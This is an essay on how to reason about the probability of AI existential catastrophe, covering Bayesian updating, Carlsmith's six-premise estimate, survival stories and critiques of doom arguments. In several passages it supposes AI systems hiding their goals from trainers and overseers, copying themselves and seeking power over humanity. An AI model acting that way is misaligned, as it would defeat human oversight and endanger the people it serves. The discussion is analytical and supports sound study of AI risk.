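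The claim that people always think new technology will end the world is wrong. This removes an argument for a very low prior but doesn't supply one for a high prior. If the reference class contains only two cases, Freitas-Groff's formula gives about 17%, which reflects the formula's starting assumption far more than the two cases. Even his longer lists leave a wide range of extinction rates possible. With his broadest categories, survival so far firmly rules out only rates of about 49% or more per category.

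Some critics make the narrower claim that believers have already warned of disaster from AI models that turned out to be harmless. A few activists may have done so. But the best-known warnings of 2023, such as the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, gave no date for a catastrophe, and a call for caution is not a prediction that disaster will follow without it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that year that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043. This doesn't do much for believers' track record, though, because a warning without a date can't be proven wrong.

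### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1% probability that AI poses an existential risk, and a believer starts with 20%. Both agree that an experiment's result is ten times as likely if AI poses that risk as if it doesn't. After they update on the result, the sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%, and the believer's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%.

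Like the neighbours who saw the wet pavement, both have updated correctly, though the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The believer concludes that the sceptic ignored the experiment, because he moved by less than one point. The sceptic sees her jump 51 points after a single result and concludes that she was looking for an excuse. Both are wrong, because each person's odds rose by a factor of ten, and the believer's odds are still about 250 times the sceptic's.

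If more results of the same strength arrive, and each is independent of the others, the two eventually come together:

| Results so far | Sceptic | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96% | 87 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |

The gap between the two sides is widest after two results, and an observer at that point might well conclude that evidence was making the disagreement worse. Independent results this strong are hard to find in the AI debate, because incidents often involve similar models and similar tests. The two sides may therefore stay in the upper rows of the table for a long time.

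Different starting probabilities don't excuse everyone who refuses to change their mind. In real disputes, people also disagree about the likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence should change their odds. If a model takes a password during a test, a believer may put the ratio at 10, and a sceptic who sees only a bug may put it at 1.2. They can find out which kind of disagreement they have by sharing these factors before they compare conclusions. If the factors are close, they should argue about the reference classes behind their starting probabilities instead of the incident. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a later study in which many of the forecasters' disagreements about AI also came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

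### A low prior is different from weak evidence

"I'm not convinced" can mean that the claim seemed very improbable to begin with or that the arguments for it are poor. Stanford's Book Haven blog, in *Tyler Cowen*, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. He could mean either, and a believer who wants to answer him needs to know which.

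Evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the prior is high or low, but someone with a low prior needs more of it to be convinced. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds. This is roughly what the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means. Whether the claim is extraordinary depends on the reference class, so the believer's best response is to argue about which class to use.

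Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes a person's probability and gives them no reason to disbelieve the claim. A person who starts at 20% and finds every argument for AI risk worthless should still be at 20%. Anyone who says "there's no good evidence, so I think the risk is negligible" is relying on a low prior that they haven't mentioned. Alexander gives the example of doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done the study, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

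Missing evidence counts against a claim if the claim gave us reason to expect that evidence. If someone claimed that all AI models above a certain size would be openly hostile, polite models of that size would be strong evidence against the claim. Most people who believe in AI existential risk do not predict open hostility in today's models, so politeness is only weak evidence against their view.

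### Does uncertainty favour either side?

Cowen objects to the search for a probability. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He therefore declines to argue with believers on their own terms. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response", he writes, and on this view every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

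He also explains why intelligent people argue themselves into fear. It is easy to describe how everything might be destroyed but very hard to describe how a transformed society would work, so "the longer you talk about it, the more pessimistic you will become", whatever the truth is. This is a good point about imagination, and it gives an outsider a reason not to treat the vividness of a disaster story as evidence.

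Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, his name for going from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it would do, and that would not be reassuring. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, study, uranium for their reactor or killing everyone. That wouldn't make the chance of being killed 1%, because the items are not equally likely and anyone can make the list longer by splitting them up.

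Extinction isn't necessarily unlikely just because each story about how it could happen is. A hundred separate stories with a probability of 0.2% each would add up to 20%. Unlikely stories in which things go well can add up in the same way.

Alexander's summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who never says that all will be well. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some. He favors going ahead because he thinks the recent period of stability is ending anyway, so people may as well get the benefits of AI in exchange for the upheaval. But he also calls existential risk "a distant possibility", which means he gives it a low probability, and agnosticism can't justify a low probability any more than a high one.

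Total uncertainty doesn't justify starting from 50% either. Alexander says you should give a statement a probability of 50% if you are totally uncertain about it, such as "are bloxors greeblic?" That may be sensible for a nonsense question, but someone could claim to be just as uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or turn out to be a disappointment, and three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of 50%. Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios applies here, since the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. His own estimate of the risk from AI is 33%, which he reached after what he describes as a lot of thought, so it should be judged by his reasons for it.

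Believers sometimes make the opposite mistake to the one Alexander describes. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel notes that very worried people often ask how the world would look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone. They are assuming that catastrophe is the default and that evidence is needed to lower its probability, whereas Garfinkel starts with a low probability and wants arguments to raise it. He also suggests why AI might stay near the top of a list of dangers even if it is not very dangerous. A person who first hears of a risk might reasonably give it a 10% probability, and if they could study it properly, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Climate scientists can use models and historical data to rule out some of the worst outcomes. Nobody can do that for misaligned AI, so the estimate stays at 10%. Garfinkel thinks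 it is coherent to worry about AI most while expecting that clearer thinking would probably show it was no big deal.

The probability of disaster that an uncertain person should start from depends on how often similar situations end badly. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, contrasts "default-success" situations such as modern aviation, where a disaster usually takes several independent failures at once, with "default-failure" situations, where accidents are the norm. A passenger who knows nothing about a particular flight should expect to land safely, but a programmer running a complicated new program for the first time should expect it to fail, however little she knows about it. Believers think that building a superintelligence will be like running the program, except that there will be no second attempt. A sceptic can agree that the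 first attempt will go wrong in some way but deny that the failure will be fatal, since most software failures are not.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Each side wants the other to bear the burden of proof. According to the description of a podcast episode that Cowen posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he complains that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A burden of proof makes much more sense for deciding what to do, as in the complaint about freedom, than for deciding what to believe.

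A believer who wants to raise a sceptic's credence in an AI existential catastrophe from 0.1% has to offer evidence, and so does a sceptic who wants to lower a believer's from 20%. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Jurors who think the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty must therefore acquit, but they don't have to believe he is innocent.

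Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on governments. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, policymakers who cannot explain where a probability came from should not impose restrictions because of it. Believers can reply that a drug manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. They can also say that companies building superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk based on their own controversial belief that they can control it. Whether the burden of proof should fall on governments or companies depends on who would be harmed by a mistake and whether they could undo it. An outsider could decide that the case for restricting open models fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still put the risk at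 10%.

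## How much confidence survives a chain of uncertain steps?

Suppose an outsider goes through the five premises of the argument for AI existential risk and finds each one 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the conclusion a probability of about 33%. With ten such premises, it would be about 11%. Believers and sceptics disagree about whether this kind of multiplication corrects overconfidence or merely produces small numbers.

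### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains a well-known calculation of this kind, an estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and can predict what they would gain from power over people.

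| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
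| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column contains *conditional probabilities*. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is how likely B is if A is true. To find the probability that several things are all true, you multiply each one's probability given the ones before it:

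$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B|A) \times P(C|A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose a student has a 50% chance of passing each of two maths exams. If she passes the first, she is probably well prepared, and her chance of passing the second might be 80%. Her chance of passing both is then 40%, rather than the 25% you would get by multiplying 50% by 50%.

Carlsmith gives 65% to his fourth premise, that power-seeking machines will do a trillion dollars of damage. He goes that high, though the premise sounds far-fetched, because he is already assuming that people badly want these systems and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. He gives only 40% to the fifth premise, that everyone will be disempowered, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of that. He doesn't go lower because a world that had let things get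 that bad might not recover in time.

Carlsmith warned readers to treat his 5% estimate as very tentative. Using low-end and high-end guesses for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to about 8%, so he had presumably also become more worried about some of the later premises. The estimates also depend on one another. In judging how hard it would be to build safe systems, Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Someone who now expects APS systems within a few years can't just raise his 65% for the first premise and keep his 40% for the third, because researchers would have much less time to solve the problem.

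### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should make forecasts by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 75%.

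As Arbital concedes, Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The error was in the probabilities Silver gave the later stages. A Trump who had won the early contests was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, just as a student who has passed one exam is probably better than we thought. Silver understood conditional probability. But it is hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row and revise your whole picture of the world as much as you would if it had really happened.

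People also tend to choose middling probabilities. If someone answers "50%" to six questions in a row, the combined probability is 1.6%, and with ten questions it is 0.1%. A sceptic who wants a small number can therefore get one by splitting the argument into more steps. Small errors also add up: raising Carlsmith's probability for each of his first five premises by ten percentage points would bring his final estimate to about 12%, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to about 2%.

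Yudkowsky also complains that people forget alternative routes to the same outcome. The last of Silver's stages was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

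Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the method "a doomed methodology", which he says he has never used. He had also cited blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other likely route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the total had exceeded a threshold he had set in advance.

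Kaufman pointed out that people successfully use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, which he says works far better than guessing the final figure directly. But those people can usually measure how many visitors reach each step, and nobody can measure how often a trillion dollars of damage leads to the disempowerment of humanity. The comparison shows that multiplying works when the inputs are good, which Yudkowsky would presumably accept.

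### Why long arguments about the future deserve suspicion

If you don't break an argument into steps, you can make the opposite mistake. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, because the details make it easier to picture. A vivid account of an AI that hides its goals, copies itself and takes over a factory may feel more likely than the claim that an AI will hide its goals. It can't be more likely, because the story includes that claim. Carlsmith notes that an argument with few premises may still depend on many things going a particular way, without the reader seeing them.

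He also has a broader doubt about his own argument. It seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The sceptics in one forecasting project similarly distrusted theory with many steps, according to Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

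Someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's warnings and still reach a low figure, because a chain is never more probable than its least probable step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. If this persuades an outsider to lower Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 10%, the total falls from 5% to 1.3%, even with every other number unchanged. Accusing the outsider of the multiple-stage fallacy would not answer that doubt, because it concerns one specific step and adds no new ones. A believer would have to defend instrumental convergence, or show that AI systems could become dangerous without it.

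An outsider should check which steps make the final probability low. A low result deserves little trust if it comes from multiplying six or seven guesses of "maybe half", but the length of the chain hardly matters if most of the reduction comes from one step that the sceptic has a good argument for doubting.

### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

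- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying us.

Humanity needs only one of these stories to work, so doom requires all four to fail. Each probability again has to be conditional, this time on the failure of the earlier stories. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. Your chances of rescue depend partly on how likely the second company is to send one if the first doesn't. If a storm has kept the first boat in port, it may well keep the second there too. Similarly, an AI system that had defeated alignment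 by hiding its goals during training might also be good at hiding them from its overseers.

If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Someone who gives the two plateaus 10% and 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40% gets 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% for every story is too optimistic because each one faces its own serious difficulty. A ban, for instance, would need the agreement of countries that each have something to gain by breaking it.

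Cappelen and colleagues believe that this approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how we will survive rather than just criticise stories about how we will die. For example, someone who is 80% confident of a plateau and wants to keep P(doom) under 5% has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if there is no plateau. Many sceptics would readily accept that. They might also add a fifth survival story, such as rival AI systems keeping one another in check. If it had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would halve the probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other survival stories but see no obvious reason to think they would justify strong optimism.

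The survival stories follow the same logic as Carlsmith's chain. Carlsmith's catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true, so the failure of any one premise is a survival story. In both cases, a string of 50% answers produces a low probability of doom. The same answers produce a high probability of doom when the steps are things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose that humanity survives only if researchers learn how to align a superintelligence, every developer uses their method, and nobody ever removes the safeguards. If each has a 50% probability given the ones before, survival has a probability of 12.5% and doom 87.5%, so middling answers now favor the believer's view.

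The choice of framing affects which possibilities people think of, and which side gains when they have no idea and say 50%. Under either framing, the probabilities of survival and catastrophe must add up to 100%. Carlsmith tried several versions of his own argument. A shorter one with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe, and one about avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of survival. He had deliberately kept the numbers consistent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. An outsider could learn more by writing down the probabilities for both framings before multiplying either set. If one framing gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other gives 60%, some of those probabilities can't reflect what the person believes.

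Totals from different authors are not always comparable. Carlsmith's 5% was for one kind of catastrophe by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity, but they don't count it as doom if AI systems take political control and leave people free to run their own lives. Their moderate optimist's figure is close to Carlsmith's only by coincidence.

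### What if the whole argument is flawed?

None of these chains has a step for the possibility that the person who built it was reasoning badly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to include it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound, meaning that its theory and its model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. X can happen when A is true or when A is false. Adding the two cases gives

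$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

An expert's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but you think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

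A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. *AI Survival Stories* also contains a small error. Someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% should get a P(doom) between about 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower end as 24%.

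The formula is hard on very confident sceptics. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. You can get there by multiplying six steps at 10% each, which is exactly the sort of chain that Yudkowsky warns about. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the sceptic's argument fails, and that the risk would be 5% if it did:

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0005$$

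Allowing for the chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong raises the estimate to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, about 500 times the original figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case in which the argument is wrong, so the sceptic could add three more steps, reducing the original figure to one in a billion, and the total would barely change. To lower the total, the sceptic would have to show that the argument is even less likely to be wrong, or that the risk would be small even if it were wrong. A second argument would help if it didn't share the weaknesses of the first.

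Now take a believer who puts the risk at 95%. If the argument has only a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk is 2% otherwise, the result is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.206$$

or about 21%. Ord and colleagues say that their correction works in both directions, pulling extremely high estimates down just as it pushes extremely low ones up. But it takes a lot more doubt to move the believer. With the sceptic's 1% chance of failure, the believer's 95% would drop only to 94%. The believer may also reply that 20% is unfair, and that the argument is 80% likely to be sound, which would give 76%. An outsider who wants to apply the formula to a believer therefore has to judge the argument itself, while a confident sceptic is in trouble as soon as anyone admits a 1% chance of error.

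The formula also needs a figure for the risk if the argument is unsound. This is roughly your prior, so reference classes can help you estimate it. Without that figure, the formula would make every absurd fear seem reasonable. For example, your argument that the kettle won't destroy the world might contain a mistake, but even then you would have no reason to fear the kettle. Someone who has already allowed for errors in their reasoning, as Carlsmith says he tried to do, would count the same doubt twice by applying the correction again.

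### Do these numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that no reference class is close enough to AI to support a probability, would say that all this arithmetic rests on guesses. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that humanity's survival wouldn't refute someone whose P(doom) is 30%, because they could say that they gave survival 70%. Some forecasters have earned trust because events they gave a 17% chance happened about 17% of the time, but those forecasts were on short-term questions with plenty of precedents. The essay contrasts P(doom) with early estimates of COVID's fatality rate. If an epidemiologist had estimated 10% instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the mistake.

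The Cosmos Institute is right that nobody can check a P(doom) this way, and that people who call their figure a rough guess shouldn't then use it to calculate how to spend billions. But the figure can still have content. If someone gives a 95% probability to catastrophe by 2070 and thinks it could come about only through Carlsmith's six steps, they have to give each step at least 95%, including the step where a trillion dollars of damage grows into the disempowerment of everyone. Other people can then ask for their reasons. The Cosmos Institute says that two people at 95% and 50% have no principled way to settle their disagreement, but they can at least find the step on which they differ, and some steps will have been tested well before 2070.

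Another reply is that people have to act on poor numbers all the time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they must work with rough and contested probabilities. The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, by funding several approaches and favouring cheap, reversible measures. That is sensible, but a government still needs some idea of how likely a disaster is to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, and leaving that estimate unstated makes it harder to criticise.

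Lohn would still ask for probabilities but would stop relying on them alone. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, a reasonable guess for the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the evidence guarantees only a 1 in 6 chance, and the chance could be as high as 4 in 6 if all three unseen sides have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure *Belief* (how far the evidence supports a claim) and the higher *Plausibility* (how much room the evidence against it leaves). The gap between them is ignorance, and it is very large for AI.

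A single probability hides that gap. On Lohn's method, someone with strong evidence and someone who admits to knowing almost nothing could both arrive at 25% for extinction by 2100. He also shows that a group at 0.1% and a group at 25% could in principle agree exactly on how much evidence there is for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. In that case, an argument about how AI might kill everyone would not bring them closer to agreement.

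Lohn acknowledges problems with his measures. They still require putting numbers on what nobody knows, and there are several rules for combining different experts' answers. If one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another 20%, their combined Belief can be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on whether the rest of their confidence counts as ignorance or as evidence of safety. In practice, he proposes that anyone who asks an expert for a P(doom) should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. Two experts could both say 50%, one because they have a lot of evidence on each side and the other because they have hardly any, and a good new experiment should move the second expert much further.

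## What does it show if an argument sounds right and you cannot refute it?

An outsider usually puts a probability on a step in these chains by reading the arguments for it and noticing how convincing they are. Alexander thinks that accepting a conclusion because every step sounds right and you can't find a mistake would be a terrible policy for nearly everyone, nearly all the time, even though it seems rational.

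In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote an alternative history of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct until he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for it. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and was convinced again, and he went back and forth like this several more times. He stopped when he read other crackpots, some of them almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and saw that their theories couldn't all be true. The story of Noah's Flood can't preserve the memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now takes the archaeology professors' word for it. If someone shows him a brilliant new argument about the Bronze Age, he will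 agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind. He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness*, a policy of not changing one's mind because of arguments one cannot reliably assess, even when they sound convincing.

### How much is a convincing argument worth?

Alexander's justification comes from Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then the fact that an argument convinced you is no evidence for its conclusion. The likelihood ratio here is your chance of finding the case convincing if its conclusion is true, divided by your chance of finding it convincing if the conclusion is false. Here are three readers who all start with a credence of 1% and all come away convinced:

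| Chance of being convinced if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 9% |

The three readers may feel exactly the same when they finish the book. They differ only in how often a false argument would have made them feel that way, and they can't work that out from the feeling itself.

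Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the Bronze Age theorist was right, which goes further than this reasoning allows. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves your credence where it was, which may be well above zero. The policy also applies to reassuring arguments, because a reader who can't tell good arguments for AI risk from bad ones probably can't tell good rebuttals from bad ones either.

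### Can you measure your own gullibility?

Your ratio depends on how much you know about the field, whether you have heard the other side, and who is making the case, since a skilled advocate can make a false conclusion sound true. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His 33% estimate for AI suggests that he doesn't put the arguments about AI in that category.

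Reading rival crackpots is an easy way to measure how often false theories convince you, which is half of the ratio. If four incompatible theories of the Flood each convince you, at least three false theories have done so. To measure how often true theories convince you, you could pick 20 old disputes that experts have since settled, without looking up who won, and read the best advocate on each side. If the winners' cases convinced you 16 times and the losers' 12 times, your ratio would be about 1.3, and finding an argument convincing should barely change your belief in its conclusion. If the losers' cases convinced you only twice, the ratio would be 8.

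Twenty disputes is a small sample, and two more mistakes would reduce that figure from 8 to 4. A bigger problem is that experts settled these disputes because decisive evidence turned up, and being good at judging old arguments about chemistry may not make you good at judging arguments about superintelligence. It's probably more useful to read a believer and a sceptic one after the other, as Samuel did. Each side convinced her while she was reading it, so feeling convinced was almost no evidence of which was right, though she could still check their individual claims.

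### Ignoring an argument because you know better

Alexander ignores arguments because he can't judge them. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends ignoring some arguments because you already know that their conclusions are false. He made this case in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) and summarises it in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024). His argument has three steps:

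1. You can know that something is true even if you can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Zeno's ancient argument that nothing moves can seem compelling at every step, and people still know that things move.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your mind.

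If you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy, you know that every argument for a conspiracy contains a mistake, and you can disregard such an argument without finding the mistake. Fantl intends this to apply to controversial subjects too, including vaccines and global warming.

Fantl also thinks that an argument with no visible flaw should move an amateur less than an expert. An expert would probably find a mistake if there were one, so failing to find one is evidence that the argument has none. Amateurs would expect to find nothing either way, which makes their failure weak evidence. Fantl acknowledges that this changes if the amateur learns that experts have also looked for a flaw and failed to find one.

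Few outsiders can use Fantl's defence against the argument for AI risk, because it requires knowing that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives that catastrophe a 5% probability doesn't know this. A believer who feels certain of doom could also use the defence to ignore every sceptic. Fantl admits that people will misapply it if they only think they know. He points out that "if the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is good advice, though people can misapply it in the same way by wrongly believing that the gun is empty.

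Even so, he is right that "you haven't refuted my argument" is not enough to show that someone should be less confident. Believers who say this to an outsider still have to show that the outsider's own reasons are inadequate. The same goes for a sceptic who presents a believer with a clever objection.

### When everything falls into place

Some arguments convince people because they suddenly make a confusing subject clear. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking about something. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so we keep looking into whatever confuses us and move on once it seems clear. This shortcut is sensible, but when a flawed theory seems clear, we can stop before we find its flaws.

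Nguyen cites studies in which people were more likely to believe a statement in a more legible font. He also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that trusting ideas that are easy to process works well when you encounter more true statements than false ones. It is less clear that true statements outnumber false ones among predictions about the distant future than among everyday information such as bus timetables.

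People who understand a subject can classify new cases quickly, see how facts connect and explain them to others. It is easier to design a theory that makes people feel they can do these things if the theory doesn't have to be true. Nguyen's main example is conspiracy theories. He quotes a believer in a flat Earth who said that the universe now felt "more manageable". His other example is numerical scores, such as a student's grade average, which is so easy to compare and pass on that people may stop asking what it leaves out.

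P(doom) has the same attraction, because "10%" is easy to remember and repeat even when nobody has said what it covers. The broader theories on each side can also be too satisfying. Someone who thinks nearly every goal would lead an AI to try to seize power can explain a lot of AI news that way, and so can someone who thinks the whole subject is marketing. If either theory seems to explain every story you read, it probably needs a closer look.

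But true theories, such as natural selection, also make things fall into place, so clarity isn't evidence that a theory is false. Nguyen compares clarity to sugar. Many people have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious, and he recommends a similar suspicion of ideas that are too satisfying. He wants people to investigate such ideas more, and he presents his own account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

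### The people at the door

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski applied Alexander's policy to AI in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, published on his website Idle Words. He recalls that in his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about fringe theories while driving home through the forests of Vermont. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He gets the same feeling from stories about superintelligence.

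Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine people in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems ironclad. You could judge them by their arguments, or you could notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. He criticises the case for AI risk in both ways, objecting to its substance and to what its believers are like. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* presented his talk favourably in June 2026.

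Matthew Gray wrote a point-by-point reply, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He counted 22 criticisms and divided them equally between the two kinds. Those about substance bear directly on whether the argument is true:

- **Cats.** Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and an AI without a body would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Gray replies that a program with an internet connection can hire someone, and that people respond to words and money in ways that cats don't.
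- **Emus.** In the 1930s the Australian army tried to massacre emus with machine guns, and the emus won. Gray answers that the more intelligent side gains from repeated encounters. People once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control.
- **The roommate.** The smartest person Cegłowski ever met spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*, so an AI might be unambitious too. Gray agrees that an AI with limited aims may be possible, but thinks companies will find it more profitable to build the other kind.
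- **Existing AI.** In 2016 progress came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, with no obvious way for a system to improve itself. Gray conceded that this might be right, and said that it was still worth starting on the problem early. The point is weaker now that AI agents do some of the work of AI research.
- **Webcams.** Cegłowski doubts that people who can't build a secure webcam could give a superintelligence the right values at the first attempt. This is a good point, but it supports the believers' third premise. Gray's answer is that researchers should look for designs that don't have to be perfect.

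Other criticisms concern only the believers. Cegłowski says that the idea encourages megalomania, that it has filled the industry with rich men who think they are Batman, and that some believers behave like the scheming machine they fear. All of this could be true even if the believers are right about AI. Gray remarks that nobody should base the nuclear security budget on their opinion of the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

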